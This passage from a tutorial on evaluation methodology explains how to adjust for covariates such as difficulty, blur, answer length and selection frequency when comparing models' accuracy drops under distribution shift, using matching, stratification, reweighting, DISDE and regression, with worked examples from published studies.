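| B | 85 | 75 | 84 | 77 | 7 |

Both models have a within-stratum drop of zero. A researcher who adjusts for blur will therefore report that fog harms neither model, although it lowers A's score by 28 points and B's by only 7. The adjustment removes the effect of fog because it compares foggy photographs only with equally blurred clear-weather ones.

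If the strata were easy and hard questions, and the shifted set had more hard ones for some unrelated reason, the same numbers would support the opposite conclusion. It would then be correct to use the adjusted drops of zero instead of the misleading raw drops.

*Applying causal inference to inform early-childhood policy from administrative data* (2023) describes the same error in education. If teacher training improves pupils' cognitive development by helping teachers interact better with them, then comparing pupils at the same level of interaction hides the benefit of training. *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* (2021) warns of over-adjustment in training image classifiers when a mediator is mistakenly included among the confounders.

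Holding a mediator fixed can be useful. If fog blurs images and also washes out colour, the drop in performance that remains after adjusting for blur shows how much harm fog does in other ways. An engineer would want to know this before spending money on software that sharpens images. But the remaining drop measures only part of fog's effect, so a paper that reports it as robustness to fog is wrong.

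A covariate can also reflect both a confounder and the shift itself. Suppose the fog photographs come from a cheaper camera, which adds its own blur. The raw drop in performance then includes the camera's effect, but adjusting for blur also removes the effect of fog. Adjusting for the camera instead avoids both problems, provided both cameras took pictures in both kinds of weather. In general, adjusting for a cause of the difference that is not part of the shift is safer than adjusting for a property that the shift also changes. Part of a dispute about GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of rewritten school mathematics problems, is whether the larger integers in some versions are separate from the intended shift.

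### Newer coding problems

Researchers often test language models on programming problems published after a model's training data ends, because the model cannot have seen the solutions. If the newer problems are also harder, a drop in accuracy may have little to do with whether the model has seen them. Difficulty is a confounder here because contest organisers set it, and the model's training cutoff doesn't affect their choice.

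*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) adjusted for problem difficulty when comparing GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo's performance on problems released before and after the models' September 2021 cutoff. The problems and their difficulty ratings came from the contest site Codeforces. The ratings describe difficulty for people, so the models' answers could not affect them. After adjustment for difficulty, GPT-4 passed more tests on pre-cutoff problems that appeared more often on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each unit increase in the logarithm of a problem's GitHub appearances was associated with 4.5% higher odds of passing a test. This association disappeared for problems released after the cutoff, as expected if GPT-4 had seen solutions to the older ones.

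Roberts and colleagues also cite a simpler comparison by Horace He, who reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had solved 10 of 10 of the easiest Codeforces problems from before 2021 and 0 of 10 recent ones. This within-stratum drop of 100 percentage points rests on only 20 problems, but a general rise in difficulty can hardly explain it if the ratings mean the same in both periods. The larger study by Roberts and colleagues is more careful but less conclusive because, as they acknowledge, an unobserved confounder might have influenced both exposure and performance. It also doesn't show that newer problems are harder in general.

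More recent work still faces this problem. *CurveShift* (2026) uses LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of dated contest problems, and in one analysis tests each of 39 models only on problems published after that model's release. As the paper notes, the result also reflects changes over time in the kind of problem, so it serves only as a robustness check. Each model also answers a different selection of problems, so even the models' accuracies could show a Simpson reversal.

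Comparing models with different cutoffs on one benchmark avoids that but introduces differences in ability. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) found a stable effect of contamination only after choosing a benchmark where the exposed and unexposed models overlapped in ability.

A user who wants help with next year's contests should not adjust for the rise in difficulty, because the model will be used on those harder contests.

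### Scanners in hospital images

Whether to adjust for the scanner in a medical study depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model is robust to a new patient population, a different scanner at their hospital is not part of the claimed shift, which is a reason to adjust for it. If the claim is that the model is robust to a new hospital, the scanner is part of the shift, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect. If the claim is about new scanners, the change of scanner is the shift itself. The glossary of *From Signals to Causes* (2026), a paper on predicting clinical risk, includes two of these roles, listing scanner type as a possible confounder of image features and disease, and a new scanner as an example of an intervention.

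*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) studies models that outline structures in medical images, and divides a performance gap among its causes instead of removing one of them. The method reweights the training data to estimate, for example, how performance would change if the hospital's rules for drawing the outlines changed but the scanner settings did not. Each cause's contribution depends on the order in which the analyst introduces the changes, so the method needs a fair way to divide the total. If two hospitals have different scanners and different patients, and no images pair one hospital's scanner with the other's patients, reweighting cannot separate the effect of the scanner from that of the patients.

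### Answer length

The length of a question is a covariate. The length of an answer isn't, because the model produces it:

$$\text{model} \rightarrow \text{answer length} \rightarrow \text{score}.$$

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) deals with such a case. AlpacaEval scores a chatbot by how often a judge, itself a language model, prefers its answers to those of a baseline model on 805 instructions. The judge favoured long answers. One version of GPT-4 had a win rate of 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

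"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" treats length as an "undesirable mediator" and fits a regression on model identity, difference in length and instruction difficulty. With the difference in length set to zero, the regression predicts the win rate for answers of equal length. After this adjustment, the win rate of the same GPT-4 version ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and a popular ranking based on human votes also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for this increase was fairly weak (p = 0.07).

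Adjusting for answer length deliberately removes one way the model affects its score. That makes sense if longer answers get higher scores than they deserve. It would be a mistake in a robustness comparison if, for example, one model cut its answers short on unfamiliar questions. The short answers would be a failure caused by the shift, and adjusting for length would hide it.

A developer can also exploit an adjustment for something the model controls. Dubois and colleagues foresaw that a developer might truncate answers to questions the model did badly on, so that the regression would attribute the poor scores to length. They added a penalty to the regression to prevent this. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes another weakness, that AlpacaEval does not check whether a model produced enough answers of comparable length to support the prediction.

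### Subgroup comparisons and causal assumptions

Fairness researchers have the same problem when they score a model separately for different groups of people and take a gap as a sign of bias. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will generally perform unequally across groups. If most patients in one group are borderline cases and most in another are clear-cut, any model will make more mistakes in the first group.

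They ask when a control variable explains such a gap, meaning that the gap disappears once the groups have the same distribution of that variable. For a model that does not use group membership as an input, the answer depends on the causal graph:

| Setting | What differs between the groups | Control that explains the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each set of features is | Features |
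| Outcome shift | How the outcome depends on the features | Neither features nor outcome |
| Label shift | How common the outcome is, where the outcome causes the features | Outcome |
| Presentation shift | How the same outcome shows itself in the features | Neither features nor outcome |

In settings where neither control works, the model's risk scores explain the gap only if the model is the best possible one for each group.

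To test a control variable, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population to match one group's distribution of that variable, then compare the resulting score with the group's own. Simulations broadly confirmed the table. They then used California census data to predict whether a person earned over $50,000 and whether a person had public health insurance, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. The features generally did not explain the gaps between groups in the insurance task, but explained them to a greater degree in the income task. The true causal graph for these data is unknown, so here the method tests the assumption that outcomes depend on the features in the same way in every group. The insurance results count against that assumption.

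The results and two of the paper's warnings also apply to robustness if the original and shifted test sets replace the groups. The first warning is that, under covariate shift, a very bad model can pass the test as easily as the best one, because controlling for features cannot distinguish a gap caused by poor fit to some kinds of example from one that no model could avoid. The second is that when the groups barely overlap in their features, controlling for features seems to explain any gap, regardless of the graph, because the method then compares a group mostly with itself. A researcher who adjusted for date, place, camera and resolution together could make any drop vanish this way.

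Using the wrong causal graph can also give misleading results when the aim is to attribute a drop in performance to specific distribution changes. In a simulation in *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022), only the relation between inputs and labels changed. With the correct graph, the method attributed none of the drop to a change in the inputs. With the arrow between inputs and labels reversed, it attributed part of the drop to a change in the labels and part to a change in how labels produce inputs.

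### Comparison with the best possible predictor

Pfohl and colleagues' warning about poor fit suggests another baseline, the score that the best possible model would get on the same shifted data. Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, used it to separate a model's degradation from a change in how hard the task itself is. They studied diagnosis from a reading such as an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Age affects both the disease and the reading, and the shift is a change in patients' ages.

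In one simulation, a higher reading indicated disease in one group of patients and health in a second group. The second group began as 40% of patients. As its share grew, a predictor that used only the reading fell further behind the best possible predictor with the same information, and once the share passed 80%, it did worse than random guessing. A predictor that also used the patient's group did not fall behind the best possible predictor with both pieces of information. The best possible scores also changed, because disease was easier to detect in the second group. The raw change in a model's accuracy would therefore have combined the effect of this difference in difficulty with the damage from the shift.

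Write $a$ and $b$ for a model's accuracy on the original and shifted sets, and $a^*$ and $b^*$ for the best possible accuracies with the same inputs. Then

$$a - b = \underbrace{(a^* - b^*)}_{\text{change in intrinsic difficulty}} + \underbrace{[(b^* - b) - (a^* - a)]}_{\text{growth in the model's shortfall}}.$$

For two models with the same inputs, the change in intrinsic difficulty is identical, so it cancels when one model's drop is subtracted from the other's. Comparing each model with the best possible predictor shows how much of its drop was avoidable, but because of this cancellation, it cannot correct a ranking by raw drop. If a change in the covariate mix unrelated to the shift being studied hurts model B more than model A, B's shortfall relative to the best possible predictor still grows by more. Correcting the ranking requires adjusting for the covariate.

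The best possible predictor is also hard to obtain outside a simulation. Koh and colleagues' retraining on wheat is a practical substitute. Ideally, they would have trained a second model on the shifted distribution alone, but they had too little data to do this for any WILDS dataset. They instead trained on a mixture of both distributions, which may underestimate the best score because the model has to fit both at once.

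Blaas and colleagues had the same problem with a public collection of 21,837 ECG recordings. They raised the share of patients over 74 in the test set from 25% to 90%, and performance fell in nearly every comparison. They had only about 3,500 training recordings for the shifted distributions, too few to train their network, so they could not tell how much of the fall came from the model and how much from older patients' hearts being harder to diagnose.

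## Matching, stratifying and reweighting

Once a researcher has a reason to hold a covariate fixed, several methods can do it. When the covariate has only a few strata, all of them can estimate the same quantity, a drop in accuracy averaged over one stated mix:

$$\text{standardised drop} = \sum_z m(z)\,[a(z)-b(z)].$$

$m(z)$ is again the mix of the population the claim is about, and $a(z)$ and $b(z)$ are a model's accuracies at $z$ on the original and shifted test sets. The methods differ in how they handle covariates with many values and in what happens where one test set has few examples comparable with the other's.

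### Matching

In exact matching, a researcher pairs each shifted example with an original one that has the same covariate value, and discards examples that have no match. A researcher matching on length, for example, would pair a 120-token question from the shifted set with a 120-token question from the original set. Each model's drop is its accuracy on the matched original examples minus its accuracy on the matched shifted examples. The researcher has to use the same pairs for both models, because different pairs could have different mixes of covariate values.

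Exact matching suits covariates with few values, such as a difficulty grade. Few examples have exactly the same length or brightness, so for these covariates researchers usually match each shifted example to the nearest original example within some tolerance. This leaves small differences within pairs, which may not average out to zero. If the shifted questions are mostly longer, for example, they will tend to remain slightly longer on average than their matches. A tighter tolerance reduces this bias but discards more examples.

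Discarding unmatched examples also changes which examples the result applies to. The matched sample has the same mix as the shifted data if every shifted example has a match, but if only the shortest tenth do, the result applies only to short questions.

Strict matching can discard too much data, as happened in Nabi's *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), which tested whether a small language model's internal activations distinguish reasoning questions from factual recall questions. Although the study did not compare robustness, its two groups of questions differed in length, as two test sets might. In the first version, which compared mathematics problems with factual questions, length alone identified a question's group with about 96.5% accuracy. Pairing questions of nearly equal length reduced this problem but left only 20 examples, too few to reliably test a classifier with 1,024 inputs.

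Nabi then added two datasets and removed duplicates, which brought the pool to 97,477 questions. The new procedure balanced the two groups within ten-token length bins instead of pairing individual questions, and it produced 400 examples, 200 in each group. Some of the increase came from the larger pool, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much strict pairing alone reduced the sample. Length still predicted the group with 64.75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, so the looser rule left some confounding.

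A classifier that used only the words in each question did far better, at 96%, so matching on length had removed little of the difference in subject matter. A robustness study that matched on length would have the same problem if the shifted set also covered different topics. Matching also assumes that the covariate is measured accurately, and a noisy difficulty score introduces its own bias.

### Stratifying and standardising

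Stratification keeps every example whose stratum appears in both test sets. The researcher divides the covariate into strata at the same points in both sets, computes each model's accuracy in every stratum, and averages the drops within strata using the weights $m(z)$. In the worked reversal, this gives an average drop of 6 points for A and 3 for B under any mix of strata.

For the earlier pair of models whose ranking depends on the mix, we can calculate the mix at which the ranking changes. If a share $h$ of the target population is hard, A's standardised drop is $2 + 8h$ points (2 on easy questions, 10 on hard ones) and B's is always 5, so they tie at $h = 37.5\%$. This threshold is often more useful to report than a ranking, because readers who know roughly what share of their questions are hard can tell which model suits them.

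The method assumes that the original and shifted examples within a stratum differ only in the shift. Wide strata can violate this. If a stratum contains all questions over 200 tokens, the original ones may cluster just above 200 and the shifted ones near 1,000, so the within-stratum drop still includes an effect of length. Narrower strata reduce this problem, but if they are too narrow, they contain too few examples to estimate accuracy reliably. Standardising can also put a lot of weight on a few examples. If the original set in the worked reversal had 1,000 questions, only 100 would be hard, and those 100 would get 60% of the weight under the shifted mix.

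Friedman, Baggett and colleagues (2026), in *InformedXRD*, standardised the results of a model that infers the symmetry of a crystal from the pattern of X-rays scattered by a powdered sample. Their benchmark has 473 measured patterns, which they sorted into four quality levels by how well a conventional fitting procedure could explain each one. Here the quality levels take the place of the two test sets, and the covariate is the correct label, one of 99 symmetry classes. The model's accuracy, in per cent, was:

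| Quality level | Patterns | Raw accuracy | Accuracy with a common label mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable | 153 | 9.80 | 10.61 |
| Recoverable | 172 | 11.05 | 13.18 |
| Poor | 74 | 10.81 | 10.71 |
| Catastrophic | 74 | 6.76 | 10.80 |

Standardising the label mix reduced the gap between recoverable and catastrophic patterns from 4.29 to 2.38 points, so the difference in label mix explained about 45% of it. The gap between poor and catastrophic patterns vanished. But the gap between recoverable and usable patterns roughly doubled, from 1.25 to 2.57 points, so raw figures can also understate a difference.

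The 45% is a rough estimate, because an accuracy of 6.76% on 74 patterns means only five right answers. The catastrophic patterns also cover only 13 symmetry classes, while the recoverable ones cover 37. At least 24 of those 37 classes have no catastrophic pattern to reweight, so we cannot tell from the data how the model would do on one.

Strata can also help predict accuracy on a shifted set that has no labels. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022) tried this in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and three shifted versions of it. They scored each photograph by the uncertainty of an ensemble of networks' predictions, averaged over training, which requires no label. The mean score was 0.357 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.538 and 0.640 on the shifted sets. Error rates rose with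 the score, and the researchers concluded that the larger share of high-scoring photographs was a major source of the drop in accuracy.

The natural prediction is $\sum_z q(z)a(z)$, a model's original accuracy in each stratum averaged over the shifted mix. It is correct only if the within-stratum drops average to zero over that mix. Even a correct prediction doesn't establish that the drop is a composition effect in the sense that matters for robustness. An unfamiliar kind of photograph may leave the networks uncertain because it is unfamiliar, in which case the score is a mediator of the shift, like blur in the fog example.

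### Weighting by a density ratio

With a continuous covariate, or several covariates at once, it is often easier to weight individual examples. To give the original set the shifted mix, each original example with covariates $x$ receives the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the densities of $x$ in the original and shifted sets. With two strata this is just standardisation. In the worked reversal, each hard original question receives a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6, and each easy one 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44.

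Densities are difficult to estimate when there are many covariates. A common solution is to train a classifier to tell the two test sets apart. Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability, according to this classifier, that an example with covariates $x$ came from the shifted set, and let $n_P$ and $n_Q$ be the sizes of the original and shifted sets. By Bayes' rule,

$$w(x) = \frac{n_P}{n_Q} \cdot \frac{\pi(x)}{1-\pi(x)}.$$

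This requires accurate probabilities, which a classifier can lack even if it classifies most examples correctly. If the sets are equally large, an original example with $\pi = 0.99$ receives a weight of 99, and one with $\pi = 0.999$ a weight of 999, so an error of 0.009 in the probability can change the example's influence about tenfold. The classifier's inputs also need the same causal justification as any other covariates. If the inputs are whole photographs, the weights may adjust for fog as well as for the camera.

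*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) uses weighting in external validation, the testing of a prediction model on patients from outside the population that supplied its development data. The study covered 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who had received a new aortic valve through a catheter. Each hospital in turn served as the external one, while the other four supplied the data for a logistic regression that predicted death within 30 days. The study measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival).

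First they considered a model meant for use at the hospitals that developed it. They weighted the external patients to resemble the development patients and compared the model's error on them with its error on held-out development data. At hospitals 1, 3 and 4, weighting shrank or removed the gap between the two errors, so the gap had mostly reflected a difference in patients. At hospital 5 a larger gap remained. Surgeons there had reached the heart through an artery in the thigh in 55.8% of cases, compared with 80% to 95% at the other hospitals, which may or may not explain the gap.

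For a model meant for use at the external hospital, the unusual patients are part of the target population, and weighting them away would measure performance on the wrong population. Azizmalayeri and colleagues therefore kept the patient mix unchanged and stratified patients by their similarity to the development data. They measured similarity with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct records. Once trained on development patients, it reconstructs unusual patients' records less accurately. At all five hospitals, prediction error was markedly higher among dissimilar patients. At hospital 4, it rose gradually with dissimilarity and then jumped in the most dissimilar tenth.

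Some of that pattern may arise because the Brier score depends on the death rate. A model that gives every patient the same probability of death, equal to the actual death rate $r$, has a Brier score of $r(1-r)$. This is 0.026 where 2.7% of patients die and 0.037 where 3.9% die, the lowest and highest rates among the five hospitals. If dissimilar patients die more often, part of the higher error on them reflects a harder prediction problem and would appear even with a very good model.

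The study uses autoencoders rather than logistic regression to measure similarity, because logistic regression can only separate two datasets with a straight boundary. In a simulation, logistic regression sometimes rated points far from the development data as more similar to it than nearer points. This is a good reason to use a more flexible method. An autoencoder's reconstruction error can sort patients into strata, but it cannot replace $\pi(x)$ in the formula for the weights because it is not a probability of belonging to either dataset.

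### DISDE

Weighting the original set to the shifted mix fails where the original set has nothing comparable to weight. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a method, Distribution Shift Decomposition or DISDE, that compares the two sets on the examples they have in common. It defines a *shared distribution* with density

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

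The shared distribution has high density where both test sets have many examples and close to zero density where either has few. If the two sets have the same mix of examples, the shared distribution has that mix too.

Cai and colleagues write their decomposition in terms of loss. In terms of accuracy, with $E_s$ for an average over the shared distribution and $E_p$ and $E_q$ for averages over the original and shifted ones, it becomes

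$$\text{raw drop} = \underbrace{E_p[a] - E_s[a]}_{\text{original to shared}} + \underbrace{E_s[a-b]}_{\text{within shared examples}} + \underbrace{E_s[b] - E_q[b]}_{\text{shared to shifted}}.$$

The original-to-shared term is large if the shifted set has more of the examples that were hard in the original set. The middle term is the average drop at fixed covariate values. The shared-to-shifted term is large if the model does badly on examples that are common in the shifted set but rare or absent in the original one. The two outer terms together make up the composition effect, and Cai and colleagues caution that the division between them can be somewhat arbitrary.

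The estimation needs only the two test sets, the model's results on them, and a classifier:

1. Train a classifier to tell original from shifted examples by their covariates, which gives an estimate of $\pi(x)$.
2. Compute the shifted share of the pooled examples, $\alpha = n_Q/(n_P+n_Q)$.
3. Give each original example the weight $w_P$ and each shifted example the weight $w_Q$, where
$$w_P = \frac{\pi}{(1-\alpha)\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}, \qquad w_Q = \frac{1-\pi}{(1-\alpha)\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}.$$
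4. Compute the weighted average accuracy on each set, dividing by the sum of the weights. These averages estimate $E_s[a]$ and $E_s[b]$.
5. Combine them with the two ordinary accuracies, $E_p[a]$ and $E_q[b]$, and subtract as in the formula.

If the two sets are the same size, the weights are proportional to $\pi$ for original examples and $1-\pi$ for shifted ones. An original example gets the most weight if the classifier would mistake it for a shifted one. The weights are also bounded. The original example with $\pi = 0.99$ now has a weight of 1.98, down from its density-ratio weight of 99.

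One of the paper's experiments tested the method on a shift that the researchers had partly constructed. They trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person was employed, and withheld each person's level of education. People in Maryland are more educated on average, and education affects employment. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia, on people outside the training data, and 61% in Maryland. DISDE attributed the drop as follows, in percentage points:

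| Term | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Original to shared | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Within shared examples | 6.29 | 0.97 |
| Shared to shifted | 1.35 | 0.68 |

The middle term accounted for about three quarters of the drop, as expected if people with the same recorded features had different chances of employment in the two states. A new model that also used education reached 70% in Maryland.

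The middle term can also contain the effect of an omitted variable. The two states in the experiment differed in their mix of education levels, and because education was not among the covariates, the effect of that difference appeared as a drop at fixed covariate values. Similarly, in a robustness comparison, the drop that remains after adjusting for difficulty may still be a composition effect of another, unmeasured covariate.

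### Running DISDE for two models

Cai and colleagues also applied DISDE to two models that identify land use in satellite images. The training images date from before 2013 and the shifted ones from 2016 onward. One model had ordinary training. The other used DANN, a method that trains a network to form internal features that look alike in both periods. The results, in percentage points, were:

| Term | Ordinary training | DANN |
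|---|---|---|
| Original to shared | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| Within shared examples | −0.04 | 5.29 |
| Shared to shifted | 4.62 | 1.49 |
| Sum | 7.40 | 7.03 |

DANN had made the network's features for the two periods more alike, as intended, but images with similar features were now harder to classify correctly in the later period. This helps explain why DANN did no better on the later images.

However, the middle row does not show which model is more robust, because the covariates in each column are that model's own internal features. The two models therefore have different shared distributions and different criteria for which images are alike, so the ordinary model's −0.04 and DANN's 5.29 are averages over different comparisons.

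To rank two models, a researcher should choose covariates from outside both of them, train one classifier on those covariates, and compute one set of weights. The same weights then apply to both models' answers, and subtracting one model's middle term from the other's gives a comparison on the same shared examples. In the worked reversal, the shared distribution is 76.4% easy and 23.6% hard, and the terms are:

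| Term | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Original to shared | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Within shared examples | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Shared to shifted | 1.5 | 14.5 |
| Raw drop | 8.0 | 23.0 |

B is ahead in the middle row, and the outer rows contain the 20 points B lost because the shifted set had more hard questions.

Using the shared distribution also means choosing a target mix. For the pair of models whose drops tie at 37.5% hard questions, A looks more robust over the shared mix, with an average drop of 3.9 points against B's 5, but B looks more robust under the shifted mix, which has 60% hard questions. Cai and colleagues tried other definitions of the shared distribution, such as one proportional to the smaller of $p(x)$ and $q(x)$, and found that the choice had little effect on their qualitative conclusions. But every such definition favours examples that both sets contain. If the claim is about the whole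 shifted set, the comparison should use the shifted mix, provided there is enough overlap.

### Lack of overlap

If the shifted set contains 1,000-word questions and the original set has none, no method can calculate a within-stratum drop for them from the data. The researcher can collect such questions for the original set, restrict the claim to lengths that both sets contain, or make an assumption about how accuracy varies with length.

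*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on images and text, sorts training examples into strata by their initial success rate. It then compares four training conditions using only the strata that occur in all four, and gives each stratum the same weight in every condition. This makes the comparison fair, but readers also need to know how much of the data it excludes.

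DISDE's shared-to-shifted term can reveal this problem, though DISDE does not remove it. In another census experiment, Cai and colleagues trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on the general population. The shared-to-shifted term was 17.21 points and the middle term was −0.01. The −0.01 applies only to the young, because the training data contained no older people. It does not show that the model is robust for older people at fixed age. When the training data included all ages but over-represented the young, the shared-to-shifted term was 5.15 points. If the two sets have no covariate values in common, there is no shared distribution and the decomposition is invalid.

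The classifier's probabilities provide an early check on overlap. If $\pi(x)$ is close to 0 for almost every original example and close to 1 for almost every shifted one, few examples are comparable. The result depends on which covariates the classifier uses. Two sets of photographs may have the same range of difficulty but be easy to tell apart by file format. A classifier that uses format would then suggest a complete lack of overlap, even though format has no bearing on the comparison. Adding a covariate can only make the sets easier to distinguish, so adjusting for unnecessary covariates can reduce overlap.

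### Regression with an interaction

Regression can handle several covariates without dividing the data into many small strata. Each row of the data is one model's answer to one question. Let $M$ be 0 for model A and 1 for B, let $T$ be 0 for the original set and 1 for the shifted set, and let $z$ be the covariate, say 0 for easy and 1 for hard. A linear regression for whether the answer is correct is

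$$P(\text{correct}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 M + \beta_2 T + \beta_3 MT + \gamma z + \delta Mz.$$

The coefficient of interest is $\beta_3$, the interaction between model and test set. It equals A's drop minus B's drop at a fixed value of $z$, so a positive value means B is more robust.

The term $\delta Mz$ is easy to omit, but the adjustment has no effect without it. Both models answer the same questions, so a regression with one slope $\gamma$ for both subtracts the same amount from each drop, and the difference between the drops doesn't change. In the worked example of a reversal, a regression that includes $z$ but omits $\delta Mz$ gives $\beta_3 = -15$ points, which is the difference between the raw drops. Adding the term changes $\beta_3$ to +3 points. A paper that omits it could therefore correctly report that it controlled for difficulty and still rank the models in the wrong order.

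If the drops vary with $z$, the regression also needs $Tz$ and $MTz$ terms, and $\beta_3$ then describes only examples with $z = 0$. The researcher can instead use the regression to predict each model's accuracy on both sets at every value of $z$, then average the predicted drops over a stated mix of $z$ values. This is standardisation with predicted accuracies in place of observed ones.

Regression adjustment assumes that the equation has the right form. The data can reveal a bad fit only where the sets overlap. Outside that range, the regression extrapolates and still gives an estimate, so checking for overlap is still necessary.

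### Odds ratios and logistic regression

Linear regression can predict accuracies below zero or above 100%, so researchers often use logistic regression, which models the log odds of a correct answer. Its coefficients correspond to odds ratios, which can differ between the strata and the pooled data even without confounding, as in the earlier example of two models taking one test.

The same can happen to one model's results on two test sets. Suppose that half of each set is easy and half is hard, so the mix does not change:

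| Stratum | Original accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Drop | Odds ratio, shifted to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 0.75 | 15 points | 1/3 |
| Hard | 0.50 | 0.25 | 25 points | 1/3 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.50 | 20 points | 0.43 |

The odds fall to one third of their value on both easy questions (from 9 to 3) and hard ones (from 1 to 1/3). On all questions together they fall from 7/3 to 1, a ratio of 3/7, or about 0.43. The overall drop of 20 percentage points is, as expected, the average of the drops of 15 on easy questions and 25 on hard ones.

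Statisticians call the odds ratio *non-collapsible*, and Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999), in *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*, stress that non-collapsibility should be distinguished from confounding. According to *Making apples from oranges*, the odds ratio changes in this way even in an ideal randomised trial of any size, whenever the added covariate is associated with the outcome. The ratio of two probabilities does not have this problem, as Pearce (2026) notes in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*. In the table, the ratio of shifted to original accuracy is 0.83 for easy questions and 0.50 for hard ones, and the total ratio of 0.71 is a weighted average of the two.

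The odds ratio of 0.43 is correct. *Marginal and Conditional Confounding Using Logits* calls an odds ratio of this kind marginal, meaning that it describes the population as a whole. A conditional odds ratio is also correct, but it measures something different: the association among people or examples with the same covariate value.

This affects the comparison of two models. Let A be the model in the table, and suppose that B's accuracy falls from 70% to 43.75% on both easy and hard questions. B's odds of a correct answer then fall to one third in each stratum, as A's do, so a logistic regression that adjusts for difficulty separately for each model shows no interaction between model and test set. Without difficulty, the regression shows an interaction, because A's overall odds ratio is 0.43 and B's is still 0.33. Whether there is an interaction therefore depends on the covariates, even though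 the mix of questions does not differ. In accuracy, A loses 20 percentage points and B loses 26.25.

A researcher who adds difficulty to a logistic regression and sees the interaction change should not conclude that difficulty confounded the comparison. It is safer to use the fitted regression to predict accuracies, average them over the stated mix, and compare the drops in percentage points. If the report has to use odds, the researcher should compare the total odds ratio with one calculated from standardised accuracies. In the table, standardising to half easy and half hard questions leaves the total odds ratio at 0.43, which correctly shows that the mix caused none of the change.

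## ImageNet-V2 and matching on a noisy measurement

Matching can fail even on a sensible covariate if it is measured only roughly for each example. This happened with ImageNet-V2, a rebuilt version of the ImageNet test set. Its creators matched new photographs to old ones on how readily people accepted their labels, but models still lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy. Another group later attributed most of that loss to the matching.

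### The replication

By 2019, researchers had tuned image classifiers against the same ImageNet photographs for almost a decade, so some of the apparent progress might have come from adapting to those photographs. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made a new test set by repeating the procedure used for the original (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They collected candidate photographs from Flickr, the site ImageNet had used, and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to check the labels.

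Workers saw photographs in grids of 48 and selected the ones that showed a given class, such as goldfish. The share of workers who select a photograph is its *selection frequency*. At least ten workers judged each candidate. The grids also included photographs from the original test set, so both sets have selection frequencies.

For each class, they then drew ten new photographs whose observed selection frequencies followed the distribution of the originals. If 40% of the original goldfish photographs had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones would too. They also built two easier sets from the same candidates. One included only photographs with frequencies of at least 0.7, and the other included the ten photographs with the highest frequencies in each class.

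| Test set | Mean selection frequency | Average change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.71 | |
| Matched | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Highest readings | 0.93 | +2.1 |

Accuracy on the three new sets rose steeply with selection frequency. Models did far worse on the matched set than on the original, even though the matched set had a slightly higher mean selection frequency and so should have been about as easy. Chance could not explain the gap, because with 10,000 photographs the margin of error on each score is only about 1 point.

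Adaptation to the old photographs was also an unlikely cause. It should have hurt the newest and most accurate models most, but each extra point of accuracy on the original set came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. Recht and colleagues acknowledged that this doesn't exclude adaptation that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount, but they concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, probably because of small variations in how people had annotated them.

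### Why equal readings can hide unequal photographs

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a more specific explanation in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Recht's team matched photographs by the share of about ten workers who selected each one. They wanted to match the true selection frequency, which is the share of all such workers who would select the photograph. An estimate from ten workers is correct on average but noisy, and the same estimate implies different true frequencies in different pools of photographs.

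The original ImageNet photographs had already passed a filter that kept those with convincing majorities. The Flickr candidates had not, so more of them were poor examples of their class. If a Flickr photograph and an ImageNet photograph both have a reading of 0.75, the Flickr one is more likely to be a poorer example whose reading is too high by chance.

Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching coins. Suppose every coin in one pile always lands heads, and every coin in a second pile is fair. If we flip each coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that landed heads every time, they match the rigged coins on the recorded flips, so no analysis of those flips can tell them apart. Another ten flips would, because the fair coins would fall back toward five heads, an effect called regression to the mean.

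### The bias in a simple model

Engstrom and colleagues also give a toy model with an exact formula for the size of the bias. In this model, true selection frequencies follow beta distributions, which cover quantities between 0 and 1. The distribution is $\text{Beta}(\alpha+1, \beta)$ for the original set and $\text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta)$ for the unfiltered pool. With $\alpha = \beta = 2$, these are Beta(3,2), with a mean of 0.6, and Beta(2,2), with a mean of 0.5.

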